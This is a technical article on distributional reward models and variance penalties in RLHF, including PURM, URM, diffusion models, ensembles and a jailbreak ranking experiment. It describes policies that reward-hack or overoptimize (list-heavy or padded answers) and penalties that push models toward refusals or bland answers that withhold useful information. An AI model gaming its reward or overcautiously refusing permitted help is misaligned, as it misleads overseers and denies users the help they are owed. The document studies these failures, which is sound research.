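overlap = √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

The overlap between two answers' score distributions is 1 when the distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they separate. An answer's uncertainty is its average overlap with a large number of other answers. Unlike the variance, the overlap stays the same when all means and standard deviations double, which is an advantage.

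Overlap is an odd measure of disagreement, though. Suppose most answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Another such answer has an overlap of 1 with them, while a contested answer with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 has an overlap of 0.69. The contested answer thus counts as less uncertain than one that everybody finds average. An answer with an exceptionally high mean also overlaps little with the rest and so counts as certain, even though overoptimization produces such answers.

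Predicting a spread did not reduce PURM's accuracy as a scorer. On RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 prompts with a known better and worse answer, PURM ranked 84.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 82.9% for a plain Bradley-Terry model. Averaging five Bradley-Terry models reached 84.8% but took five times the compute. Other experiments tested whether PURM's uncertainty responds to flipped labels and unfamiliar topics, and used it to train policies.

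### Learning from ratings and graded labels

Ratings on a fixed scale avoid much of the identification problem, because a rating has a unit. If one answer receives a 1, a 5 and another 5, the spread is there in the data. (This assumes that annotators use the scale in the same way, and the one who gave the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 points shows that this can fail.)

The Uncertainty-aware Reward Model (URM) of Lou and colleagues learns from HelpSteer2's ratings of several attributes, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each attribute, and they tried two ways of training it. The likelihood loss makes the observed rating R as probable as possible under the predicted normal distribution. Apart from a constant, it is

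(R − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ

The first term grows as a rating moves away from the mean μ, but more slowly when σ is large, and the second term grows with σ. For many ratings of the same kind of answer, the loss is lowest when μ is their average and σ² is their variance.

The regression loss instead draws a score from the predicted distribution and takes its squared distance from the rating. On average this equals

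(R − μ)² + σ²

The only way to lower the second term is to reduce σ, whatever the ratings are. Lou's team showed this in an appendix and found that σ fell to around 0.01 in training. They suggest that the remaining σ indicates how familiar the model is with an input. This is plausible, because training would have shrunk σ most for common kinds of input, but the remaining σ has nothing to do with how much annotators disagree.

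The regression loss produced a more accurate scorer than the likelihood loss. The base reward model ranked 84.4% of RewardBench pairs correctly. Versions trained from it reached 88.3% with plain scores, 87.6% with the likelihood loss and 89.9% with the regression loss. The order was the same on a second base model. Lou and his co-authors therefore used the likelihood version where they needed uncertainty and the regression version where they wanted accuracy.

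Even the likelihood version may not have learned how much annotators disagree, because the public release of HelpSteer2 at first contained only aggregated labels. A model trained on one aggregated rating per answer can only learn how much these ratings vary among answers it represents similarly. That variation combines differences in quality that the model does not detect with any disagreement that remains after aggregation.

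Zhang and his co-authors trained on the individual labels instead. Their mean-variance model also predicts a normal distribution for each answer, but it uses how strongly annotators preferred one answer to the other. Two scores that differ by less than 0.5 count as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 counts as a slight preference for either answer, and a larger difference counts as a significant one. The model assigns a probability to each of the five labels, and training minimizes the KL divergence between these probabilities and the shares of annotators who chose each label.

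Applied to the two cases that comparisons couldn't separate, the thresholds give different predictions:

| Label | Gap 1, standard deviations 1 | Gap 2, standard deviations 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 36% | 57% |
| A slightly better | 28% | 13% |
| Tie | 22% | 11% |
| B slightly better | 11% | 8% |
| B significantly better | 4% | 11% |

When the distributions are wide, strong preferences are common in both directions and mild ones are rare. Graded labels therefore carry information about the spread that a bare choice lacks, although the positions of the thresholds between grades are assumed. Telling wide distributions from narrow ones would take many labels per pair, and a typical pair has three to five.

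The researchers also drop the assumption that the two scores are independent. The same person judges both answers, and if the answers are similar, the scores will be too. The variance of the difference between the scores becomes σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B), where the correlation ρ is the share of annotators who called a tie, multiplied by a constant that the researchers tuned. With standard deviations of 1, a correlation of 0.5 halves this variance from 2 to 1. The correlation comes from the labels, so it is available only in training. At test time the model uses only its predicted means and variances.

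### Opinions with two peaks

A normal distribution has one peak, but opinions about a contested answer may have two, as the scores of 2 and −2 for the car-ban answer do. The normal distribution with the same mean and variance as those scores peaks at 1, a score that nobody gave, and puts 28% of scores above 2, although nobody scored the answer higher than 2.

A five-class classifier can represent such opinions. Zhang's team trained one on HelpSteer2 to predict what share of annotators would give an answer each rating from 1 to 5, again by minimizing the KL divergence from the actual shares. To estimate how divisive an answer is, they multiplied the predicted probability of a 1 by that of a 5. The product is 0.25 if the annotators divide evenly between 1 and 5, 0.19 if they divide three to one, and 0 if they all give a 3. It is also 0 if they split between 2 and 4, so it misses milder disagreements.

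Quantile regression, which Nicolai Dorka applied to reward models in 2024, predicts a series of cut-off points: the score below which 10% of ratings fall, the score below which 20% fall, and so on. For the 10% point, the loss multiplies each rating's distance from the prediction by 0.1 if the rating is above it and by 0.9 if the rating is below it. This loss is lowest when one rating in ten falls below the prediction. For the car-ban answer, the cut-offs under 25% should be −2 and those over 25% should be 2. Wang and colleagues, who propose an alternative, object that the cut-offs can come out in the wrong order, with the 20% point below the 10% point, and that they are unstable at the extremes. Their claim that quantile grids and categorical models cannot represent several peaks is too strong, as the car-ban example shows.

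Their own design, published in September 2026, uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. They add random noise to a known rating and train a small network to predict the noise, given a language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer. To score a new answer, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which yields one possible rating. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 ratings, whose distribution can take any shape, including two clusters. They trained the main version on 569,000 examples with ratings on up to 19 attributes.

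A second version learned from 273,000 comparisons without ratings, so the researchers made up ratings of 0.5 for each winner and −0.5 for each loser, and added a Bradley-Terry loss. If similar answers win with probability p, these ratings have a variance of p(1 − p), so they carry no information beyond how often such answers win. A more flexible distribution doesn't remove this limit of comparison data.

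For the version trained on ratings, they compared the samples with the individual human ratings of HelpSteer2 answers using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points the predicted ratings would have to move to match the human ones. For helpfulness, rated from 0 to 4, the distance was 0.80, against 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the dataset's overall distribution of ratings for every answer. For correctness, the diffusion model was also closer on this measure (0.85 against 1.02), but the baseline did slightly better on two other measures. So the model has learned something about individual answers, but not a great deal.

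The predicted distributions had more than one peak for 55.5% of the answers whose helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points, and for 37.6% of those on which annotators nearly agreed. The first group makes up 43% of all answers, so an answer whose prediction has more than one peak belongs to it about 53% of the time. Using multiple peaks as a yes-or-no detector of disagreement would give an AUROC of about 0.59.

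The diffusion model's accuracy averaged 66.2% over five benchmark suites, compared with 62.3% for a single-score model with the same training data and base model, 66.1% for URM and 64.1% for the better of two quantile models. Much of its lead over the single-score model comes from one suite, RMB, where the diffusion model scored 78.0% and the single-score model 64.6%. Without RMB, URM would be ahead of the diffusion model by about two points. A single-score model of similar size from 2025, trained with far more data, reached 76.9%, so data seems to matter more for accuracy than whether a model predicts a single score or a spread.

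### How well do these models find divided pairs?

Zhang and his co-authors give the most direct comparison, because they trained every 8-billion-parameter model on the same labels. Accuracy is the share of all annotators' choices that a model's means or scores predict, so disagreement among annotators keeps it well below 100%.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
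|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, aggregated labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Regression, every label | – | – | 0.675 | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance, comparisons only | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, label shares | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Five-class classifier | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

For the mean-variance models, a low value of |μ(A) − μ(B)| − λ(σ(A) + σ(B)), with λ tuned on 500 other pairs, is taken as a sign that a pair diverges. All three distributional models detect diverging pairs better than chance, and the two that learn from the shares of labels lose hardly any accuracy.

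The model in the fourth row is trained with the distributional preference learning loss. Its accuracy is barely above chance, whereas in Siththaranjan's experiment a model trained with the same loss matched a standard model. The datasets here are much smaller, and Zhang's version ignores ties and the strength of preferences, so the low accuracy may be due more to the training set-up than to the loss. Still, the result suggests that learning two numbers per answer from choices alone is fragile.

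The classifier's AUROC of 0.648 on HelpSteer2 is the best detection result in the comparison, but it is low. If its suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width for diverging and other pairs, the centres of the two curves are only about half a standard deviation apart. Diverging pairs make up 15% of HelpSteer2. Under the same assumption, if developers penalized the 15% of pairs with the highest suspicion scores, only a little over a quarter of those would diverge, compared with 15% for a random choice. The penalty would miss nearly three quarters of the diverging pairs.

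The true ability is probably somewhat better than measured, because whether a pair counts as diverging depends on only three to five annotators. If 20% of the population prefers B, four annotators will all prefer A 41% of the time, and a model that correctly predicts the split will look wrong. A perfect predictor of the population's opinions would therefore score below 1, though nobody has worked out by how much. The test has about 75 diverging pairs, so the margin of error is around ±0.07, and the classifier's lead over the mean-variance model on HelpSteer2 (0.648 against 0.582) could be due to chance.

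The most extreme predictions may be more useful than the average ones. Zhang's team ran the classifier over answers from five leading language models to WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and inspected the 50 prompts it rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some answers complied and others refused, and 8 had underspecified requests. They don't give the rates among ordinary WildBench prompts, so it is hard to tell how much the classifier's selection raised these numbers. A developer could use this ranking to choose prompts for people to review, since a false alarm wastes only some reading time.

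When the predicted spread is used as a penalty, any error in it changes an answer's reward. The little evidence on selection suggests small benefits. When Wang's team chose the best of several answers by the diffusion model's mean minus 0.4 standard deviations instead of by the mean alone, accuracy rose by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. All these detection results also come from held-out pairs that resemble the training data. Optimization moves a policy toward answers unlike those, where the variance head can be wrong too because it is learned, like the score.

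## Why can penalizing disagreement suppress answers to contested questions?

Penalizing the spread of human judgements could do harm even if the reward model predicted that spread perfectly. Answers that take a position or serve one group of users tend to divide people more than bland answers do, so the penalty moves the policy towards bland answers. The size of the shift depends on the penalty coefficient, on β, and on how much the spread varies between answers to the same prompt.

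### Only differences in spread count

Write μ(y) for the mean reward of an answer y and σ²(y) for the variance of people's judgements of it. If developers subtract λσ²(y) from the reward, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp([μ(y) − λσ²(y)] / β)

Dividing the probabilities of two answers, A and B, shows what the penalty does:

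P(A) / P(B) = starting ratio × exp([μ(A) − μ(B)] / β) × exp(−λ[σ²(A) − σ²(B)] / β)

The first exponential is present even without the penalty. The second contains the penalty's whole effect and depends only on the difference between the two variances. If people disagree equally about every answer to a prompt, the difference is zero and the best policy is the same with or without the penalty. For example, if some strict annotators take a point off every answer, they add the same variance to each one, and it cancels.

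On most contested questions, some answers divide people less than others. For the car-ban prompt, suppose three quarters of the annotators rate an answer in favour of the ban 2 and one quarter rate it −2. Each annotator gives an answer against the ban the opposite rating, and everyone rates an overview of the arguments 0.5. The table assumes that the starting model gives each answer a probability of one third, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5.

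| Answer | Mean | Variance | Probability without penalty | Probability with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the ban | 1 | 3 | 57.4% | 25.9% |
| Argues against the ban | −1 | 3 | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Gives an overview | 0.5 | 0 | 34.8% | 70.5% |

The answer for the ban is still 7.4 times as likely as the answer against it because their variances are equal, but both lose more than half of their probability to the overview. Many people would be happy with this result for a political question, but the same arithmetic applies to matters of taste. One MultiPref prompt asks for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and the penalty would favor a safe poem over an odd one that some readers love and others hate.

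A refusal can also be penalized, because its reward can have a large spread when annotators disagree about refusing. Zhang and colleagues found that refusals were a common cause of disagreement in MultiPref. When a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one answer objected to the idea, another listed some methods, and the annotators were divided. The penalty favours whichever answer has a small spread without a very low mean, which could be a refusal, a vague answer or a list of options.

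### Where the cancellation is only approximate

The formula describes a policy that has reached the exact optimum for each prompt. Actual training approaches that optimum through many small updates, and variance shared by all answers can affect those updates.

Giving every answer to a prompt the same penalty doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, because the ranking of the answers stays the same. *Poolwise* (2026), a paper on using reward models to compare answers across prompts, points out that such a penalty does affect comparisons between prompts. If developers discard training data whose variance exceeds a fixed threshold, they lose contested prompts altogether, even when every answer to them has the same variance.

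The effect of a penalty also depends on the training algorithm. In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) studied PPO (proximal policy optimization), then the usual algorithm for RLHF. PPO trains an extra network to predict the average reward that the policy will get on a prompt, and reinforces an answer according to how far its reward exceeds the prediction. Suppose a shared penalty takes 1.5 off every answer to a prompt. If the prediction has also fallen by 1.5, the penalty has no effect. Until the network has learned to predict the lower rewards, every answer looks 1.5 worse than it otherwise would, which pushes PPO to lower the probability of whichever answers it sampled.

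Wu's team prove that a shift of this kind changes PPO's updates if the prediction network starts from the same weights. The harm is probably limited, because subtracting a constant from all rewards doesn't change the average update (before PPO's limit on large updates comes in). The shift therefore mostly adds noise rather than steadily pushing the policy away from contested questions. Reward clipping is riskier. If trainers limit rewards to a fixed range and the shared penalty takes every answer below the lower limit, all the answers get the same reward and the policy can't learn which is better. The algorithm Wu's team propose avoids the first problem by using the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, which cancels any shared amount.

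The variance of an ensemble's reward scores is not well defined until the offsets between its models are removed. Suppose one reward model scores answers A and B at 2 and 0, and another scores both at 0. The variance is 1 for A and 0 for B. Now add 2 to both of the second model's scores. Its Bradley-Terry predictions stay the same because they depend only on the difference between scores, but the variance is now 0 for A and 1 for B. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding*, a study of reward model ensembles, note that such offsets also make the median and the minimum meaningless, and they remove the offsets with a training term like the one in *RewardUQ*.

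### The Pell Grant

The college admissions assistant described by Siththaranjan and colleagues is a case in which suppression does obvious damage. They suggest that 80% of its users might have high incomes, and they describe information about the Pell Grant as a great benefit to low-income students and a small inconvenience to the others. They don't put numbers on this, so let the information be worth 10 to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to the rest. Then

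mean = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1.2

variance = 0.2 × (10 − 1.2)² + 0.8 × (−1 − 1.2)² = 19.36

An answer that leaves the information out is worth 0 to everybody, so its reward has no variance to penalize. Without a penalty, the answer that includes the information has the higher reward, 1.2. With a penalty, its reward is 1.2 − 19.36λ, which falls below 0 once λ exceeds about 0.062. The car-ban table uses a λ of 0.5, about eight times that threshold, which gives a reward of −8.48.

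Increasing the benefit to the low-income students can make the policy leave the information out, because the mean grows linearly with the benefit while the variance grows roughly with its square. At λ = 0.05, information worth 10 to these students has a penalized reward of 0.23, so the policy favours including it. If it were worth 20 to them, the mean would be 3.2, the variance 70.56 and the penalized reward −0.33. The policy would then favour leaving it out, even though nobody would be worse off than in the first case and one user in five would be much better off.

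Other forms of risk aversion lead to the same result. The mean minus one standard deviation is 1.2 − 4.4 = −3.2, and any quantile below the 80th percentile, including the median, is −1.

So far we have assumed that the reward model gives the true mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a model trained on ratings by least squares learns the average utility, given enough data. But most reward models learn from comparisons. Here 80% of users choose the answer without the grant, so by the Borda count result a Bradley-Terry model again puts the grant answer about 1.4 lower, whether the grant is worth 10 or 10,000 to the minority. Even without any penalty on disagreement, at β = 1 the policy makes the grant answer a quarter as likely, relative to the other answer, as it was under the starting model. With the true mean as the reward, it would have become 3.3 times as likely.

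Predicting a distribution of scores doesn't correct the error. If scores follow normal distributions, a model can predict that 80% of people choose an answer only by giving it a higher mean than the other answer. The grant answer therefore starts with a mean that is too low, and a variance penalty then lowers its score further.

In a system trained on comparisons, then, the Pell Grant answer would lose even without the penalty. The penalty does decide the outcome when the reward model has learned correct means from ratings. It also does so when most people like an answer but some strongly dislike it. The case for the car ban is an example, since Bradley-Terry training favours it and the penalty puts it behind the overview. Comparisons work against answers with a few enthusiastic supporters, and the penalty works against both those answers and answers with a few determined opponents. Neither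 works against an answer that nearly everyone finds acceptable.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer, which must also meet a mild condition on its shape. The variances are then equal too, so the penalty lowers every answer's score by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking. The researchers don't claim that average utility is always the right goal, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

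### A formula that accepts any spread

The variance penalty that Hahami and colleagues derived for normal distributions is a special case of their effective reward,

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

which accepts whatever distribution the reward model predicts. As β grows very large, this becomes the ordinary mean. As β approaches zero, it becomes the lowest score in the distribution, which is the worst-case rule that Coste and colleagues tried with ensembles.

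Opinions about the grant take only two values, so their distribution is far from normal. The table gives the effective reward of the answer that includes the information, calculated both ways. The policy favours leaving the information out whenever this reward is negative.

| β | Normal formula, μ − σ²/(2β) | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| 7 | −0.18 | 0.21 |
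| 4 | −1.22 | −0.17 |
| 1 | −8.48 | −0.78 |

The normal formula gives −8.48 at β = 1, although nobody rates the information below −1. Hahami and his co-authors warn that this formula is too pessimistic when β is small and can give a value below the lowest score in the distribution. They still recommend it as a default for small ensembles, because a few models can't precisely estimate the finer features of a distribution. The exact formula penalizes disagreement less, but it also favours leaving the information out when β is below about 5.2. When β is below about 4.5, no benefit to the low-income students, however large, would change this.

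Penalizing disagreement can suppress these answers because the adversary behind the formula gives more weight to low scores. Its best way to worsen the distribution is to multiply the probability of each score r by exp(−r/β) and rescale. For the grant, this cuts the share of low-income students from 20% to about 8% at β = 10, and to about one in 240,000 at β = 1. At β = 1, the effective reward is therefore nearly the same as if only the high-income students had been asked.

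Such an adversary is reasonable if the spread reflects ignorance. In that case, nobody knows the true reward, and the policy will drift towards answers whose reward the model overestimates, so it makes sense to assume that the truth is worse than the average guess. But for the grant, the developers know that about 20% of users have low incomes, and nothing the policy does will change this. Assuming a worse distribution means discounting people whose opinions are already in the data.

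Hahami and colleagues recognize part of this problem, since they require the variance to track epistemic uncertainty. But they also say their framework can use any distributional reward model, including PURM and Dorka's quantile regression, which predict a wider spread when people disagree. Using these models in the formula can suppress contested answers, as in the grant example. The paper contains no training runs that would show how much this matters.

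They also derive an optimistic version, +β log E[exp(r/β)], which raises the reward of uncertain answers. They describe it as the best way to use an uncertain reward model when robustness is not a concern. At β = 1, it gives the grant answer a reward of about 8.4, compared with −0.78 for the pessimistic version. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't determine whether to raise or lower a reward. The reason to lower it is that the policy may exploit errors in the reward model, which doesn't apply when the uncertainty reflects a difference of opinion.

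### Exploits that everybody likes

A penalty on spread can also miss the answers it was meant to stop. If an exploit gets a high score from every annotator and every reward model, there is no spread to penalize. Coste and colleagues reason that the worst-case rule prevents overoptimization as long as at least one model in the ensemble does not overestimate the reward. But models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes.

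Eisenstein and colleagues looked for mistakes shared across an ensemble of reward models. They trained five copies of a language model from scratch with different random seeds, turned each into a reward model, and trained policies against each one and against the ensemble. A chat assistant trained for helpfulness came to write roughly half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human preference data. A policy trained against the ensemble to summarize forum posts doubled the length of its summaries. Policies trained to write factually consistent summaries wrote shorter ones and left out numbers.

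For the lists, only three of the five individual models produced a share near one half, so agreement was incomplete. The ensemble in these comparisons also averaged the scores without a penalty. But the summaries changed in the same direction under every model, which suggests that a penalty on disagreement would have subtracted little. Eisenstein and his co-authors explain that optimization can move a policy so far from the training data that all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

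A penalty can even make such an exploit more likely. Suppose a policy has two answers with equal starting probabilities. One is the honest case for the car ban, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 3. The other is a fluent, padded answer that misses the point, but all the annotators and models score it at 1. Without a penalty, each keeps a probability of 50%. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the padded answer's probability rises to 82%. Probabilities must sum to one, so any probability a contested answer loses goes to the other answers, including the exploits.

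Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, explicitly makes the opposite assumption, that the expected error in the reward is at most some function that rises with both ensemble disagreement and annotator disagreement. Her method discounts rewards where either kind of disagreement occurs. Widely liked exploits break this assumption unless the limit is very loose. Contested answers don't break it, because their error can be anywhere below the limit, including zero. For the same reason, the assumption doesn't justify penalizing them. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in tests on grid worlds and simulated robots, where disagreement among three synthetic annotators represented ambiguity and noise. No group of users in these environments benefits from an answer that others dislike, so the method had no legitimate contested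 answers to suppress.

### Has anyone seen this in a trained policy?

A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment comparing answers to contested prompts from policies trained with and without a penalty on annotators' disagreement. Such an experiment may exist, but for now the claim that these penalties suppress contested answers rests on the derivation above and on indirect evidence.

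The closest evidence comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues, who tested how reward models ranked answers but did not train a policy. When they scored answers by a very low quantile of the predicted reward distribution, the models chose refusals over jailbroken answers more often. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted on such prompts in their data, so the harmful answers had a wide spread of predicted rewards and scored low at that quantile. The researchers wanted this result, but the calculation does not distinguish a harmful answer from a useful one that some people dislike.

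The usual experiments on overoptimization would probably not reveal this problem. Many of them measure quality with a single gold reward model, so their results can't show losses to a minority. Language models used as judges have their own biases. Zhang and colleagues tested a widely used judge on MultiPref pairs in which one answer complied, the other refused, and the annotators were divided. The judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On underspecified prompts, another judge gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked for clarification. A penalty that moved a policy towards refusals would therefore probably lower its benchmark scores, while one that moved it towards broad overviews might well raise them. These changes would reflect the judge's preferences as much as any loss to users.

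Imperfect predictions would also make the effect smaller than in the examples here, which assume that the reward model predicts the spread exactly. The best detector that Zhang and his co-authors trained was only moderately better than chance at finding divided pairs. Suppose a variance head predicts 2 for the answer that argues for the car ban and 1 for the overview, when the true variances are 3 and 0. At λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the penalty then multiplies the odds of the first answer against the overview by 0.61, instead of the 0.22 that perfect predictions would give. Such errors reduce the penalty on some contested answers, but the same variance head will also overestimate the spread of answers that hardly anyone disputes and penalize them for no reason.

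## When is a penalty on disagreement justified, and what are the alternatives?

Developers sometimes want to suppress an answer that divides people. For example, annotators judging helpfulness may like a harmful answer that alarms those judging harmlessness, and most developers would side with the second group. The best evidence for penalizing disagreement comes from such answers.

### The jailbreak experiment

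Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how often reward models prefer a harmful answer to a safe one. They collected 187 pairs of ChatGPT and Claude responses to jailbreak prompts, with one safe and one harmful response in each pair. They fine-tuned several reward models from Llama-2-7B, an open language model, on Anthropic's HH comparisons.

The original labels were used at first, but they let a reward model tell from the prompt which instruction the annotators had followed. Most prompts in the harmlessness half of the dataset try to provoke bad behaviour, while the helpfulness half consists mostly of ordinary requests. To remove this clue, GPT-3.5 was used to relabel a random half of the comparisons according to the opposite instruction.

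They scored each answer by the mean of its predicted score distribution and also by the distribution's 0.01 quantile, which 99% of judgements are predicted to exceed. For a normal distribution, this quantile is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary requests on which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that annotators judged more helpful.

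| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, mixed labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, mixed labels, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, mixed labels, scored by 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mixed labels, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
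| Categorical, mixed labels, scored by 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the quantile reduced the number of pairs in which the categorical model chose the harmful answer from 60 to 25, without lowering its accuracy. For the mean-and-variance model, the number fell from 57 to 38 and accuracy fell by two points. Without the quantile, both distributional models did worse than the standard model, which chose the harmful answer in 47 pairs. The categorical model's improvement of 22 pairs over the standard model is too large to be due to chance, but the mean-and-variance model's improvement of 9 could be. With the quantile, both are about two points less accurate than the standard model on ordinary requests.

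The mean-and-variance model may have done worse because comparisons don't determine its variances. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that adding two coarse "anchor" labels to the comparisons solves this problem in theory, and reports that the labels made such a model more resistant to reward hacking when a policy trained against it.

The experiment did not train a policy, so it only tests how reward models rank existing answers. Training would move a policy towards new answers that score well at the 0.01 quantile, including any whose spread the reward model underestimates. The relabelling also put more disagreement into the data than the annotators had expressed, so the quantile might help less with ordinary labels. Because the accuracy test uses ordinary requests, it can't show whether the quantile also suppresses useful answers that divide people, such as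 advice on the Pell Grant.

### Reasons to penalize disagreement

One reason to penalize disagreement is that an average can hide a failure. If half of the annotators check an answer for helpfulness and score it 3, and the other half check it for harmlessness and score it −3, its mean is 0, the same as that of a dull answer that everyone scores 0. Subtracting half the variance leaves the dull answer at 0 and lowers the other to −4.5. Here, disagreement is a sign that the answer violates one of the objectives.

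*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) tested a similar idea by training policies. They gave each answer up to 17 rewards, one for each requirement, and penalized the variance among these rewards so that doing well on one requirement could not make up for failing another. On HealthBench, a benchmark that grades medical answers, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 0.254 over five training runs, compared with 0.207 for GDPO, a competing method. This supports the argument when developers know the requirements and want every answer to meet all of them, which is not the case when annotators disagree about length.

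A value judgement can also justify the penalty. A developer may believe that preventing harm to a few people matters more than pleasing many, and no experiment could prove this belief wrong. But the penalty serves this judgement only if the people who would be harmed give the low scores. In the Pell Grant example, the low scores instead come from high-income students who find the information a slight nuisance.

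Suppose we instead measure how much each student loses compared with the answer that is best for them. If the answer includes the information, high-income students lose 1 and low-income students lose nothing. If it leaves the information out, high-income students lose nothing and low-income students lose 10. A developer who wanted to keep the worst loss small would include the information. The penalty leads to the opposite choice because it measures the spread of opinions about each answer separately, without accounting for what people lose when the policy gives a different answer.

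Scoring answers by a low quantile also gives small groups a lot of power. If the reward model learned the spread correctly, any group with more than 1% of the annotators could determine an answer's 0.01 quantile by giving it the lowest rating. Siththaranjan et al. point out that annotators can already gain from misreporting their preferences under ordinary preference learning, because it works like a Borda count. Using a low quantile would make this easier for people who want to suppress an answer.

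The third reason, from Lou and colleagues, is that high uncertainty of either kind makes a reward unreliable. They tested this on 2,000 held-out prompts, leaving out comparisons in which either answer's uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Their reward models agreed with the preference labels more often on the comparisons that remained. However, if 60% of people prefer A to B, even a perfect reward model will match a randomly chosen person only 60% of the time. Leaving out contested pairs therefore raises agreement with the labels even when the model's scores for those pairs are correct.

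### Which disagreements deserve a penalty?

Careless labels don't indicate that an answer violates an objective or harms anyone. They make a single label unreliable, but a reward model learns from many. If slips add a variance of 1 to each label and 400 labels bear on an answer, slips add only 1/400 to the variance of the average. A penalty on spread is still based on the full 1. It would be better to collect more labels or stop using careless annotators.

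These reasons don't apply to matters of taste either. Someone who wanted a 53-word answer about necklaces and got 356 words has lost only a minute of reading time. The answer breaks no rule, and its average score correctly reflects that some people like long answers and others don't. Yet verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in the samples that Zhang and colleagues studied by hand, far ahead of safety. A penalty on all disagreement would therefore mostly affect questions of style.

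The case for a penalty is much stronger in disputes about safety. An answer that lists ways to physically discipline a pet could lead to an injured animal, whose preferences the annotations don't record, while a refusal does the user little harm. Zhang and his co-authors note that some developers deliberately have their models refuse if anyone thinks complying would be unsafe, which is a strict form of risk aversion.

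But a refusal can do harm, for example when a patient asks how much of a painkiller is too much. Annotators could be as divided about this question as about the pet, and the penalty would then be the same. It makes more sense to collect separate safety ratings and penalize only their spread, and only on prompts where a refusal does little damage. Developers with such ratings could also set a minimum safety score and not penalize disagreement at all.

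### Asking the user what they meant

If people disagree because a prompt is ambiguous, the policy can ask what the user meant. Ordinary preference labels discourage this because annotators usually see only the next reply, and a complete answer based on a guess looks more useful than a question.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) moved the labelling of responses to after a simulation of the rest of the conversation. They took questions to which different annotators had found different answers, and simulated one user for each answer. If the model asked a clarifying question, each simulated user replied and the model then gave a final answer. The label depended on how many users ended up with the answer they expected. If three users expect different answers, a direct answer can satisfy only one, while a good clarifying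 question can satisfy all three. If they all expect the same answer, a clarifying question has no advantage, and ties count in favour of the direct answer.

This improved F1, which measures the overlap between given and expected answers, by 4–5% over standard labels for three base models. It also made models 3% more accurate in judging when to ask. The simulated users always knew what they wanted, and the questions had short factual answers, so the gain could be smaller with real people and open-ended requests.

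Without special training, models are bad at choosing when to ask questions. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) studied dialogues in which a model has to work out which object the user is referring to. Its untrained baseline asked a question in 51.9% of the dialogues that needed none and in 26.1% of the ambiguous ones. Most of these questions were offers of help, such as adding an item to the cart. After supervised fine-tuning, a model answered after the right number of questions in 89.1% of dialogues that needed two and 66.7% of those that needed three. ArCHer, a reinforcement learning method, reached 64.7% and 34.2%. *SpeakRL* (2025) had more success with reinforcement learning, rewarding models for asking the right question at the right time in 25,000 synthetic conversations. It reports that they completed more tasks with shorter dialogues.

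Asking a question can also reveal hidden context. If the college admissions assistant asks about a student's family income, the reply becomes part of the prompt, and the policy can give each student suitable advice. But people may be unwilling or unable to answer. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) points out that users may not know enough to say which interpretation they meant, and considers showing them several interpretations with an answer to each.

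### Answering in several ways

An Overton response, named after the "Overton window" of views the public finds acceptable, covers the range of reasonable positions. It suits the car-ban question, where people disagree about the conclusion but could all benefit from a fair account of the arguments. It works less well when annotators disagree about length, because covering more views makes an answer longer. It also can't settle whether to comply with a harmful request.

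Which positions count as reasonable depends on who decides. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that benchmarks can only measure coverage of the viewpoints their collection process captures. For example, a benchmark built from one country's online platform will reward a model for covering that country's opinions.

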